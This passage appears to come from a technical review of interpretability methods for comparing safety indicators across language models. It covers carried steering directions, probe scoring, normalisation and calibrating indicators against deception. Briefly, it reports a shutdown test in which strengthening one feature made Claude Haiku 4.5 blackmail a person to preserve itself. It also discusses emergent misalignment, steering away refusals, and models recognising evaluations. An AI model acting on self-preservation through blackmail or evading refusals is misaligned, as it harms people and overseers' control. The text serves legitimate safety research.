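The coherence check matters because automated judges can misclassify incoherent text. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested one steering method that left only 9.5% of the answers to harmful requests coherent. The judge counted the incoherent answers as compliance, so from the scores alone, the model appeared to have stopped refusing.

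### Stray code in four model families

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) applied several of these controls to carried directions. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour on unrelated requests. Syed fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and tested them on 115 prompts, most of which had nothing to do with programming. Each model put code, or references to insecure coding, into 4 of its answers before fine-tuning and 43 to 76 afterwards. These counts do not measure how insecure the code was.

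For each model, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the mean last-layer activation before fine-tuning from the mean after it. Removing a model's own direction cut the number of answers with stray code by 21 to 51. Syed then used ridge regression to carry the directions between models. Six of the twelve carried directions cut the number by 13 to 46, and the other six had almost no effect.

A carried direction failed a control if the control produced at least half the direction's reduction. All six effective carried directions failed the random control, and five also failed the orthogonal control. The table gives reductions out of 115 answers, using the most effective source for each target.

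| Target | Native direction | Random, native length | Carried direction | Random, carried length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38 | at most 2 | 43 (from Gemma) | at least 22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51 | at most 2 | 46 (from Qwen) | at least 23 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 38 | at most 2 | 25 (from Qwen) | at least 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | varied with the seed | 0 (from any source) | – |

Syed concludes that carried directions have real but non-specific effects, but the carried directions may simply have been too long. In Llama, a random push as long as the native direction changed at most 2 answers, while a random push as long as the carried direction changed at least 23. Length probably explains that difference, and almost any push as long as the carried directions would probably have suppressed stray code. Shortening them to the native length would make the test fairer. The reduction of 46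 is therefore not evidence of shared meaning, but the experiment doesn't rule out shared meaning either. Syed also reports only whether each carried direction passed, so some may have been almost twice as effective as their controls.

The refusal directions that Armstrong and colleagues carried did much better. With suitable fitting prompts they matched the native effect, while random directions did almost nothing. Several differences could explain the contrast:

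- **Coverage.** Syed fitted the maps on 115 prompts, although the models have more than 1,500 dimensions, so the maps may have lost much of each direction.
- **Model size.** Syed's models were small. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Armstrong and colleagues carried refusal successfully from and to a model with 1 billion parameters.
- **The concept.** Developers train chat models to refuse, whereas stray code came from one brief round of fine-tuning, which may leave a different trace in each model.
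- **The outcome.** Armstrong and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests, which a random push rarely does. Syed suppressed an unusual habit, which general disruption can also do. Adding the native directions to the original models raised stray code from 4 answers to 14 in Qwen and not at all in the others.

Neither study varies one of these factors while holding the rest fixed. A direct test would carry the directions for refusal and stray code between the same models with the same map. The last difference also matters for evaluation awareness. If researchers remove a carried direction and the model stops mentioning tests, they need to show that a random push doesn't have the same effect.

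### Maps that can only rotate

One way to limit what the map can build is to allow only rotations (including reflections). For two models of equal width, researchers look for the matrix R that minimises

‖Y − XR‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the orthogonal Procrustes solution is R = UVᵀ. For models of different widths, the same formula rotates the part of the source space that best matches the target and drops the rest.

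A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't make a small difference larger. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 0.01 units along one source coordinate and by 3 units along the corresponding target coordinate. Regression with a small enough penalty can multiply the difference by 300, while a rotation leaves it at 0.01. A difference that small also has almost no influence on which rotation fits best.

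In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) measured how much is lost by allowing only rotations. For each word, they calculated the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted rotations on 6,000 words for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, then tested them on 300 other words.

The researchers tested how each carried direction affected other words as well as the intended one. Steering a model towards "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They recorded how each carried direction changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, then compared that pattern with the one produced by the target model's own direction. For directions carried by rotation, the rank correlation was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear maps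 reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotations achieved about 92% of the correlation possible with a linear map. Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs scored about zero.

A matching pattern over thousands of words is better evidence of shared meaning than a change in one behaviour, because it is hard to produce by accident. However, these were ordinary words, not safety concepts. When two models were each steered with their native direction for the same word, the side effects correlated at only about 0.45, so even ordinary words have only roughly the same role in different models.

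Bosco and Srinivasan used rotations to test whether transformers and models with other architectures represent harm and refusal similarly. They carried directions from Llama-3.1-8B into Falcon-Mamba-7B (a larger Mamba model), RWKV-6 (which also relies on a running state) and Zamba2-7B (a hybrid of Mamba and a transformer). They also carried directions from Mistral-7B into Falcon-Mamba.

In Falcon-Mamba, the carried harm probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording, while a probe using only surface features scored 0.54. Since a perfect score can hide differences, the researchers also tested the carried and native probes on each of eight prompt categories after leaving that category out of the fitting. Both averaged 0.95, but on the hardest category the carried probe scored 0.75 and the native probe 0.78. Their shared difficulty with this category is better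 evidence that they measure the same thing than their high scores on the easy ones. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the carried probe's AUROC fell to 0.33.

Carrying the probe also helped when labels were scarce. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the carried probe caught 74.2% of harmful prompts from an unseen category, compared with 62.8% for a probe built in the target model with the same small number of labelled target prompts. Removing the carried refusal direction weakened refusals in all three target models, but the effect was clearly larger than that of removing a random direction only in Falcon-Mamba and in Zamba2's Mamba component.

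A rotation has some freedom to construct the target's refusal direction, although Bosco and Srinivasan argue that it has none. In 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters and can turn any single direction into any other. If the fitting prompts include harmful and harmless requests, the best-fitting rotation, like a regression, will tend to align whatever separates the two groups in each model. A stricter control would mismatch prompts only within each group. If the carried probe still worked, the grouping alone could explain its success.

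Their random control for steering has a similar gap. They sent random source directions through the map and then removed any component along the target model's refusal direction, so the control can't detect a map that turns every direction into refusal.

### How much the choice of layer matters

A carried direction can fail because layers are poorly matched, even if both models represent the concept. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of pairing layers for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One matched layers by relative depth, and the other learned, for each prompt, how much every source layer should contribute to each target layer. The rest of the map had the same design in both.

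The table shows how often the correct activation was the closest match to the mapped one and how well a carried probe detected wrong answers to trivia questions.

| Transfer | Correct match, relative depth | Correct match, learned layers | Probe AUROC, relative depth | Probe AUROC, learned layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sizes | 73% | 83% | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Larger to smaller | 76% | 85% | 0.654 | 0.658 |
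| Smaller to larger | 69% | 81% | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The learned maps roughly followed relative depth, but they used a band of source layers for each target layer. Restricting each target layer to a single source layer gave much worse matches. An apparent difference of 0.03 or 0.04 in AUROC between two models could therefore come from the choice of layers alone.

The learned map mixes layers differently for every prompt and then applies a small nonlinear network, so it has more freedom than a rotation to produce the expected answer. Its better transfer is therefore not stronger evidence of shared meaning.

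Steering may also work when layers are only roughly matched. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, *VERS* found that a carried direction had similar effects at layers 22 to 30 but a weak effect at layer 18. Where researchers read a direction can matter more than where they add it. Bosco and Srinivasan got usable refusal directions from what a block adds to the residual stream, while directions read from the accumulated stream often led to incoherent text at the strengths they used.

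### Carrying an activation reader to larger models

Researchers have also tried to carry over a tool that describes activations in words. *VERS* uses two networks trained on Qwen3-1.7B. One describes an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. The researcher edited descriptions of moments when the model was about to doubt its work and used the edits to build the direction, which also reduced doubt in larger Qwen3 models when carried over by linear maps.

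| Model | Text saved, carried direction | Text saved, mapped-random direction | Reconstruction by the 1.7B reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 30.2% | – | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −6.6% | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −7.2% | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −3.5% | not tested |

The carried direction shortened the models' answers to mathematics problems, while random directions sent through the same maps lengthened them. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the direction and not from the maps. The researcher tuned the direction's strength in each larger model to bring the reduction in length close to the source model's, so the similar reductions don't show that the direction is equally strong at every size.

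The reader transferred less well. Reconstruction, the share of variance in the original activations that the rebuilt activations explain, fell from 0.632 to 0.334 and 0.386. With the maps alone, reconstruction was 0.584 and 0.686, so most of the loss came from converting activations to text and back.

The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger models. Where the small and large models differed in how likely they were to express doubt next, the differences between their descriptions correlated only weakly with that gap (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19). The descriptions mostly reflected the text that both models had read, so if a carried reader's description mentions a test, the prompt alone might explain why.

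A good match between two models' activations doesn't guarantee an effect on output. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained maps between models' activations. For three pairs of models, the maps found the correct activation among 20 candidates 45 to 50% of the time. For only one pair, inserting the mapped activations changed the output more than a control did. With 30 trials per pair, the test could easily have missed small effects.

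### What the results allow researchers to conclude

The table assumes that the native direction works in the target. If it doesn't, a failed transfer is uninformative.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The carried direction works, but so do random directions of the same length | The target is sensitive to large pushes; shared meaning remains untested |
| It beats random directions, but not shuffled-label or mapped-random ones | The examples or the map may explain the effect |
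| It beats all three, but only with a flexible map fitted on prompts about the concept | Both models separate those prompts, perhaps for different reasons |
| It also works with a rotation and on held-out categories, and the output stays coherent | The models probably represent a related concept |
| Its side effects also match those of the native direction | This is strong evidence that the two directions have the same meaning |
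| The carried probe works, but steering does not | The probe may be useful for detection; a shared effect on behaviour remains unproven |
| Neither works | The map, the layers or the concept may be at fault |

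## Putting indicator scores on a common scale

Indicator scores for the same concept may not be comparable across models, because most scores also depend on a model's width, depth or activation size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows how this can create a false trend. The experiment steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. With the same raw strength and a fixed layer, the effect grew steadily with model size. Correcting any one of three choices removed the trend: the unit of strength, the outcome measure, or the layer and strength used for steering.

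### Raw projections

A raw projection measures how far an activation extends along a direction of length 1, so it grows with the activation's norm, or length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason why deeper models tend to have larger norms. If L layers each add an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so the norm is about √L, or 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64. A concept that accounts for the same fraction of the activation's length in both models then has a raw projection twice as large in the deeper one.

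How much the norm actually grows depends on the model family. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Including this cancellation in the simple calculation lowers the norm after 64 layers from 8 to about 6.2. The norm barely grows in the model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), because its designers rescale the stream as contributions accumulate.

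The usual correction divides the gap between the two classes by the spread within them:

Δ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / s,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average readings on test and ordinary prompts, and s is the standard deviation within each class. If the readings follow normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A Δ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a Δ of 2 to 0.92. Unlike AUROC, Δ keeps growing when the classes are almost perfectly separate.

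Researchers can also divide the gap by the typical norm at that layer. Norms within a layer are usually similar enough for this. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that the standard deviation of the norms was at most 14.6% of their mean after the first few layers in eight models.

The two corrections can rank models differently. Suppose models A and B both have a typical residual-stream norm of 100. In A the gap is 4 and the within-class deviation is 2, while in B both are 8. The gap is 4% of the norm in A and 8% in B, but Δ is 2 in A and 1 in B, so the concept would be harder to detect with a probe in B. A team therefore has to decide whether to compare the signal's size or how easy it is to detect.

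### Cosine similarity

Cosines help researchers judge whether two directions in one model, such as those for test recognition and refusal, are related. The chance level depends on width. The squared coordinates of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d. The cosine with any fixed direction behaves like one of these coordinates, which gives it a typical size of 1/√d. Dividing by this spread gives

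z = cosine × √d.

A cosine of 0.1 is about 4.5 chance deviations from zero at a width of 2,048 and 9 at a width of 8,192.

The formula assumes that directions are equally likely to point anywhere, whereas real activations mostly vary along a few directions. For two vectors drawn from the activations' own distribution, the spread is closer to 1/√D, where D is the effective number of dimensions. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that D does not grow with width. After removing the directions most closely tied to the next token, Guda measured a D of 36 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has a width of 8,192, and 65 for GPT-OSS-120B, which has a width of 2,880. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore 0.6 chance deviations from zero in Llama and 0.8 in GPT-OSS. Guda's 224 prompts were variations on 14 questions, so more varied prompts would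 probably give a larger D.

Patrawala and colleagues also found that the simple formula overstates how many standard deviations a cosine is from zero. At a width of 4,096, it puts a cosine of −0.1 more than 6 standard deviations away. When they instead sampled vectors from the layers' actual outputs, a typical pair of opposing contributions had a cosine nearer −0.2 but was only about 3 standard deviations from zero.

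The most reliable baseline comes from control directions, which researchers build the same way as the safety direction but from unrelated labels. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts in a base model and its successors. The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Under distillation, 38 directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation there does not by itself show a change specific to safety.

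Cosines between whole activations have another problem, because in some models all activations point in nearly the same direction. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measured this tendency, called anisotropy, in twelve models and found values from 0.491 to 0.997, where the maximum is 1. Subtracting the average activation removes much of the shared component. Removing the dominant directions is riskier, because they can carry real information. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found cases where removing ten of them made cosine slightly less accurate.

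### Explained variance

A few dominant coordinates can also distort explained variance, the usual measure of how well an SAE or a map reproduces activations. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 9,000 and 1,000 others have a variance of 1 each. An SAE that captures all the variance of the large coordinate and half that of the others explains 95% of the total. In a model without the large coordinate, an SAE that does equally well on the other 1,000 explains only 50%.

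*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that most transformers normalise the residual stream before each block, so one coordinate can grow very large without much effect on what the next block computes.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before calculating explained variance brings both figures in the example to about 50%. Researchers can also insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. For a safety indicator, they should also report the variance explained along the indicator's direction, because a good overall reconstruction can still miss that direction.

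### Probe scores and the number of labels

A wider model gives a probe more weights to estimate from the same labelled examples. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, derived how much accuracy this costs. Suppose the readings have the same spread in every dimension and the true separation between the classes is Δ. With n examples per class and width d, a probe based on the difference between class means has an accuracy of about

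Φ( Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 2d/n)) ).

The table applies the formula to a concept with Δ = 2 in every model.

| Width | Examples per class | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Unlimited | 84% | 0.92 |
| 2,048 | 128 | 63% | 0.68 |
| 8,192 | 128 | 57% | 0.60 |
| 8,192 | 512 | 63% | 0.68 |

The concept is equally strong at both widths, but with 128 examples it appears weaker in the wider model. Quadrupling the number of examples along with the width removes the difference.

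This problem is smaller in real models because their activations don't vary equally in all dimensions. Larger models needed fewer labels on Wu and Wei's fitted curve. A rule that gives wider models proportionally more examples could therefore favour them unfairly.

A better approach is to train every model's probe on the same number of examples and dimensions, using the same examples for each. Researchers calculate the principal components of each model's activations on unlabelled text and use the first r as the probe's inputs. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), reducing activations to 64 components changed the AUROC of mean-difference probes by less than one percentage point. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues proved in *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) that, for a simplified model, strong compression works best when labels are scarce and unlabelled data is plentiful.

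A safety concept that rarely varies in ordinary text may fall outside the first 64 components, so researchers should repeat the test with more components. They should also plot each model's score against the number of labels. If a model's score is still rising at the largest number of labels, a probe could score higher with more labels.

Training a probe on random labels provides a further check. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that a probe's accuracy means little without this control, because a flexible probe can learn patterns that the model doesn't represent as a concept. *To See or To Please* (2026) found that random-label probes using 1,000 examples and 128 components stayed at or below 53% accuracy in every layer of three vision-language models.

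### The best layer and relative depth

Many studies train a probe at every layer and report the highest AUROC, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score. Across the 20 models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.66 when averaged over all layers and from 0.60 to 0.86 at the best layer.

Some of these peaks may be noise. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), layers 11 to 15 of Gemma 3 4B scored 0.62, 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so a real signal would be unlikely to rise and fall this much from one layer to the next.

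Scores from random directions give a rough estimate of the noise. On 120 prompts, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that ten random directions had an average AUROC of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If chance scores varied by that much around 0.5, independently at each layer, the best of 16 layers would average 0.68 and the best of 80 would average 0.74. Picking the best layer inflates scores less in real models because their layers are correlated, but a best-layer score of 0.70 from so few prompts is still weak evidence.

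The first remedy is to choose the layer using one set of prompts and compute the final score on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* divides its prompts into eight groups, chooses the layer using seven and tests on the eighth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which group was left out.

If researchers report the best layer, they need a null baseline that includes the layer search. They can adapt the permutation test that Gröger and colleagues designed for similarity scores, by shuffling the labels instead of the prompts and repeating the whole search each time. If they accept reversed scores, counting 0.35 as 0.65, they must do the same in the shuffled runs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) puts 12 neutral directions through the same layer selection as its probes.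 This is the right kind of comparison, but 12 directions are too few to estimate the 95th percentile precisely.

Reading every model at the same relative depth avoids a search over layers but assumes that models reach the same stage of processing at the same relative depth. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, the evaluation signal peaked at relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97 in the Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 0.02 and 0.03 in those with 14 and 32 billion. A team that read all four models near the final layer could wrongly conclude that the signal was missing from the larger two, when its peak had moved to an early layer.

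The peak can also shift between models of the same size. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, the best layer of Gemma 3 4B was 32 in the base model and 13 in the instruction-tuned version. Researchers should therefore plot the whole curve against relative depth. They can also report the average score over a broad band of layers. This average doesn't rise just because a model has more layers, but it dilutes a signal that only a few layers contain.

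### Steering strength

Activation norms differ so much between models that the same steering vector can be a large push in one and a negligible push in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength relative to the norm:

h′ = h + c‖h‖v,

where h is the activation, v is a direction of length 1, and c is the strength. With c = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the activation in every model.

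In the Qwen3 experiment, the raw steering vectors were between 12% and 27% as long as the activations, with no clear relation to model size. Even after rescaling, steering at a fixed relative depth was unreliable. Two-thirds of the way through each model, with c = 1, steering passed the researchers' tests for 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts, from the smallest model to the largest. When they chose the layer and strength using other concepts, the rates were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

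The corrected effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. This result is consistent with either no change as models get larger or a moderate increase.

The same relative strength also has different effects in different models. Armstrong and colleagues needed a push of 0.1 times the median norm to make Gemma-2-27B refuse at least half of harmless requests, and 0.8 times to make Llama-3.1-8B do the same. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) found that the strength needed for half the maximum effect differed across models by a factor of 479 in raw units and 21.7 after dividing by the norm. Most of the remaining difference came from Gemma-3-12B.

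Massive coordinates may explain part of this. If one coordinate accounts for most of the norm, a push of 10% of the norm is large compared with the other coordinates. Gemma-3-12B fits this explanation. Its half-maximum strength was about 2,320, or 6% of the typical norm of 40,000 that Sadeghi and Becker measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, the half-maximum strength was about half the typical norm. These figures are rough because the two studies may have used different layers.

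### When one ratio hides two changes

Suppose a push of the same strength changes 40% of a small model's answers but only 16% of a large model's. The large model might need a stronger push to respond as much, which pharmacologists would call a difference in potency. Or it might not respond as much however strong the push, which they would call a difference in efficacy.

In this invented example, the response at strength c is

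E × c² / (c² + m²),

where E is the maximum response and m is the strength that produces half of it. The small model has E = 80% and m = 1. Large model A has the same maximum but m = 2, while large model B has m = 1 but a maximum of only 32%.

| Strength | Small model | Large model A (less potent) | Large model B (less effective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 26% |
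| 4 | 75% | 64% | 30% |

At strength 1, large models A and B both respond 0.4 times as much as the small one. At strength 4, the ratio rises to 0.85 for A but stays at 0.4 for B. A safety team would conclude that a stronger intervention would work on A but not on B.

Pinto found this ambiguity in real models by steering each one at many strengths, first in ordinary chat and then as a tool-using agent. Pinto compared two uses of one model rather than two model sizes, but the problem is the same. In all five cases Pinto scored, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For one direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio ranged from 10.05 to 0.84.

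A single ratio could hide changes in opposite directions. As an agent, Llama-3.1-8B needed more steering than in chat to reach half its maximum effect (5.9 instead of 4.8), while Qwen2.5-7B needed less (20.6 instead of 33.0). But the ratios taken at one steering strength for each model were almost identical (1.00 and 1.04).

Pinto recommends comparing the half-maximum strengths. When both come from the same model, their ratio doesn't depend on the unit of strength. From chat to agent, the half-maximum strength dropped by 886 units for Gemma-3-12B and 12 for Qwen2.5-7B, but in both models the agent needed about 62% of the strength used in chat. The units don't cancel when the two strengths come from different models.

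The maximum also needs careful interpretation. Pinto's fitted maxima differed by at most 0.013 between chat and agent use, but when steering removes refusals, the effect can't increase once none remain. A model can reach that limit whether it started with many refusals or few. Pinto therefore uses "efficacy" in a narrower sense, to mean whether the output remains coherent at a given steering strength.

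This check prevented one serious error. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at strength 43 as the output became incoherent. A curve fitted through this drop suggested a large loss of potency, while the measured points suggested a gain. Pinto excluded the case.

A single slope has the same weakness as a single ratio. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the responses at different strengths. In the Qwen3 experiment, the effect rose and then fell as strength increased, so the slope would depend on the range of strengths tested. The researchers should publish the whole curve for each model, including the maximum effect, the strength that produces half of it, and the point where the output stops being coherent.

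### No score ignores every change

Researchers have proposed several scores that don't depend on units or dimensions, but each is invariant only to certain changes.

| Score | Unaffected by | Still affected by |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in within-class deviations along one direction | Rescaling or rotating the whole space | The mix of prompts; the choice of direction |
| Gap adjusted for the full covariance | Any invertible linear change of coordinates | The number of examples relative to width |
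| AUROC | Any change to the readings that preserves their order | Labels, layer search and a ceiling at 1 |
| Cosine × √width | Rescaling, rotation and, for random directions, width | The effective number of dimensions |
| Score above a shuffled-label null that repeats the search | Inflation from searching more layers | Signal that a probe misses for lack of labels |
| Steering strength as a share of the norm | Rescaling the whole space | Dominant coordinates, the layer and the model's sensitivity |
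| Ratio of half-maximum strengths | The unit of strength, within one model | Differences in units between models |
| Effective number of dimensions | Rescaling and rotation | The variety of the prompts |

Wider invariance can come at a price. The gap adjusted for the full covariance is

Δ = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ),

where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. No invertible linear change of coordinates affects it, which seems ideal for comparing models. But researchers have to estimate Σ, and with fewer examples than dimensions they can't invert the estimate. Wang and Jiang's formulas show the cost even with more data. With 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 examples per class and a true Δ of 2, a probe that knows Σ reaches about 79% accuracy, while one that estimates it reaches 72%.

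Before comparing any models, a team should therefore list the changes that should not affect its score. For a monitor, the list might include changes in units, rotation and the number of layers, but not extra noise, which makes the monitor worse. The team can test the score on a single model by multiplying all activations by 3, rotating them, adding random coordinates or including duplicate layers in the search. If a change on the list alters the score, the team needs another score or a correction.

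### Choosing the horizontal axis

A trend also depends on how researchers measure size. A dense model's parameter count is a reasonable guide to the computation it uses for each token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so it is close in size to a dense 32-billion-parameter model by total parameters but much smaller by active parameters.

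Suppose an indicator has these values in four models:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Indicator (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1.2 |
| Mixture of experts 30B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 0.9 |
| Dense 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 1.8 |
| Mixture of experts 235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 1.6 |

The indicator rises steadily with active parameters but goes up and down with total parameters. Neither count determines a model's width. Llama's width doubles from 8 to 70 billion parameters, whereas the two GPT-OSS models have the same width despite a sixfold difference in total parameters. Errors caused by width can therefore produce a trend with model size in one family but not the other.

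Training compute accounts for how much text a model was trained on. A common estimate is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. By this estimate, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion. Developers don't always publish the number of tokens, and the estimate doesn't account for data quality or much of what happens after pretraining.

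Better training can raise capability without changing size. Llama-3.1-8B, its instruction-tuned version and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it have the same architecture and number of parameters. They share one position on a size axis, so any difference between their indicators looks like noise. Using measured capability as the axis would separate them, but the result would then depend on the benchmark. The comparison can also become circular if the benchmark tests the same skill as the indicator, such as recognising what kind of task a prompt contains.

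The right axis depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what to expect of its next model should use capability measured on tasks unrelated to the indicator. A researcher who wants to know whether size itself causes a change needs models trained on the same data with the same method. Even models from a single family may not qualify. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* warns that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, so the slope it reports describes a sequence of models rather than the effect of adding parameters.

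## Tying the indicator to behaviour within each model

Rescaling puts indicator scores in common units, but models with equal scores can still behave very differently. Researchers can instead calibrate each model's indicator against a behaviour they can observe in every model, such as deceiving a user. This converts each reading into a frequency of that behaviour, which has the same meaning in every model. Similarly, a mercury thermometer measures the height of a column and an electrical one measures resistance, but both give a temperature once calibrated in melting ice and boiling water.

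### A calibration protocol

1. Choose a behaviour and score it identically in every model, with the same prompts, definition and judge.
2. Collect cases with and without the behaviour from each model, and record the indicator for each case.
3. In each model, fit a curve that converts the indicator into the frequency of the behaviour.
4. Intervene on the indicator's direction to test whether it influences the behaviour.
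5. Keep the curve fixed and check its predictions in new situations.

A common choice for step 3 is the logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs)),

where s is the indicator's score, p is the frequency of the behaviour, and a and b are fitted separately in each model. In this invented example, a is −5.4 and b is 8 for a small model, while a is −5.8 and b is 4 for a large one.

| Raw score | Deception rate, small model | Deception rate, large model |
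|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 10% |

A score of 0.4 in the small model and a score of 0.9 in the large one both correspond to a deception rate of 10%. A team comparing the raw scores would conclude that the large model was more than twice as deceptive. If both models scored 0.6, the team would see no difference, even though the small model would deceive users more than ten times as often.

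The curve needs enough cases at each score. With 200 answers at a given score and a true deception rate of 10%, the measured rate will usually fall between 6% and 14%. Seeing no deception in 300 answers rules out only rates above about 1%.

The fitted curve also depends on the mix of cases used to fit it. Suppose a model deceives users in 5% of conversations, but the team collects equal numbers of deceptive and honest ones to save effort. A score that the curve converts to a 50% chance of deception then corresponds to only a 5% chance in ordinary use. The team has to correct for this separately in each model, because the models' true rates of deception may differ.

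Calibrating with a standard logistic fit makes the average prediction equal to the observed rate in the cases used for the fit. Averaging each model's calibrated scores over those cases therefore just returns the behavioural rate the team already knew. The indicator adds information only about individual cases or situations where nobody has measured the behaviour, so the check in step 5 is essential.

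### Reading a concept and causing a behaviour

A score can predict a behaviour without having any influence on it. Even when a concept does influence the behaviour, the best direction for detecting it may be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker tested this in their three models with a series of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where δ is again the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within each class, which helps a probe. A very large λ gives the plain difference between the means.

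Suppose a concept raises two coordinates by 1 each, but the first has a within-class variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The best probe has weights (1, 1/9) and an AUROC of 0.77, while the mean difference, (1, 1), has an AUROC of 0.67. But if the second coordinate mainly determines the model's answer, pushing along the probe's direction will barely affect the answer.

Sadeghi and Becker found the same split in practice. They compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment while holding the disruption to unrelated text equal. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean differences had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. The directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

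For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference, depending on the model. A team that steered with its probes could therefore see a threefold difference between models because of the choice of direction. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

Features that look alike can also have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Strengthening one of the features made the model blackmail the person to preserve itself, but none of the other features had this effect.

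Two of these features fired on similar text and promoted similar words, but the one that changed the behaviour connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the other connected to later features about describing it. If researchers matched features between two models only by the text that activates them, they could pair a feature for acting on desperation with one for describing it.

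A simpler example from the same work shows why one failed intervention does not prove that a feature has no effect. Two features responded to the colour green. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, and suppressing the second did nothing. But when they asked for green's hexadecimal code, suppressing the second changed the answer to the code for blue.

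Examining later connections helps slightly in predicting which feature will matter. In ten groups of similar features, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, its rankings scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. The score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and the feature's later connections. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and for now, finding out which features matter still requires intervening on them.

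### Two indicators anchored to misalignment

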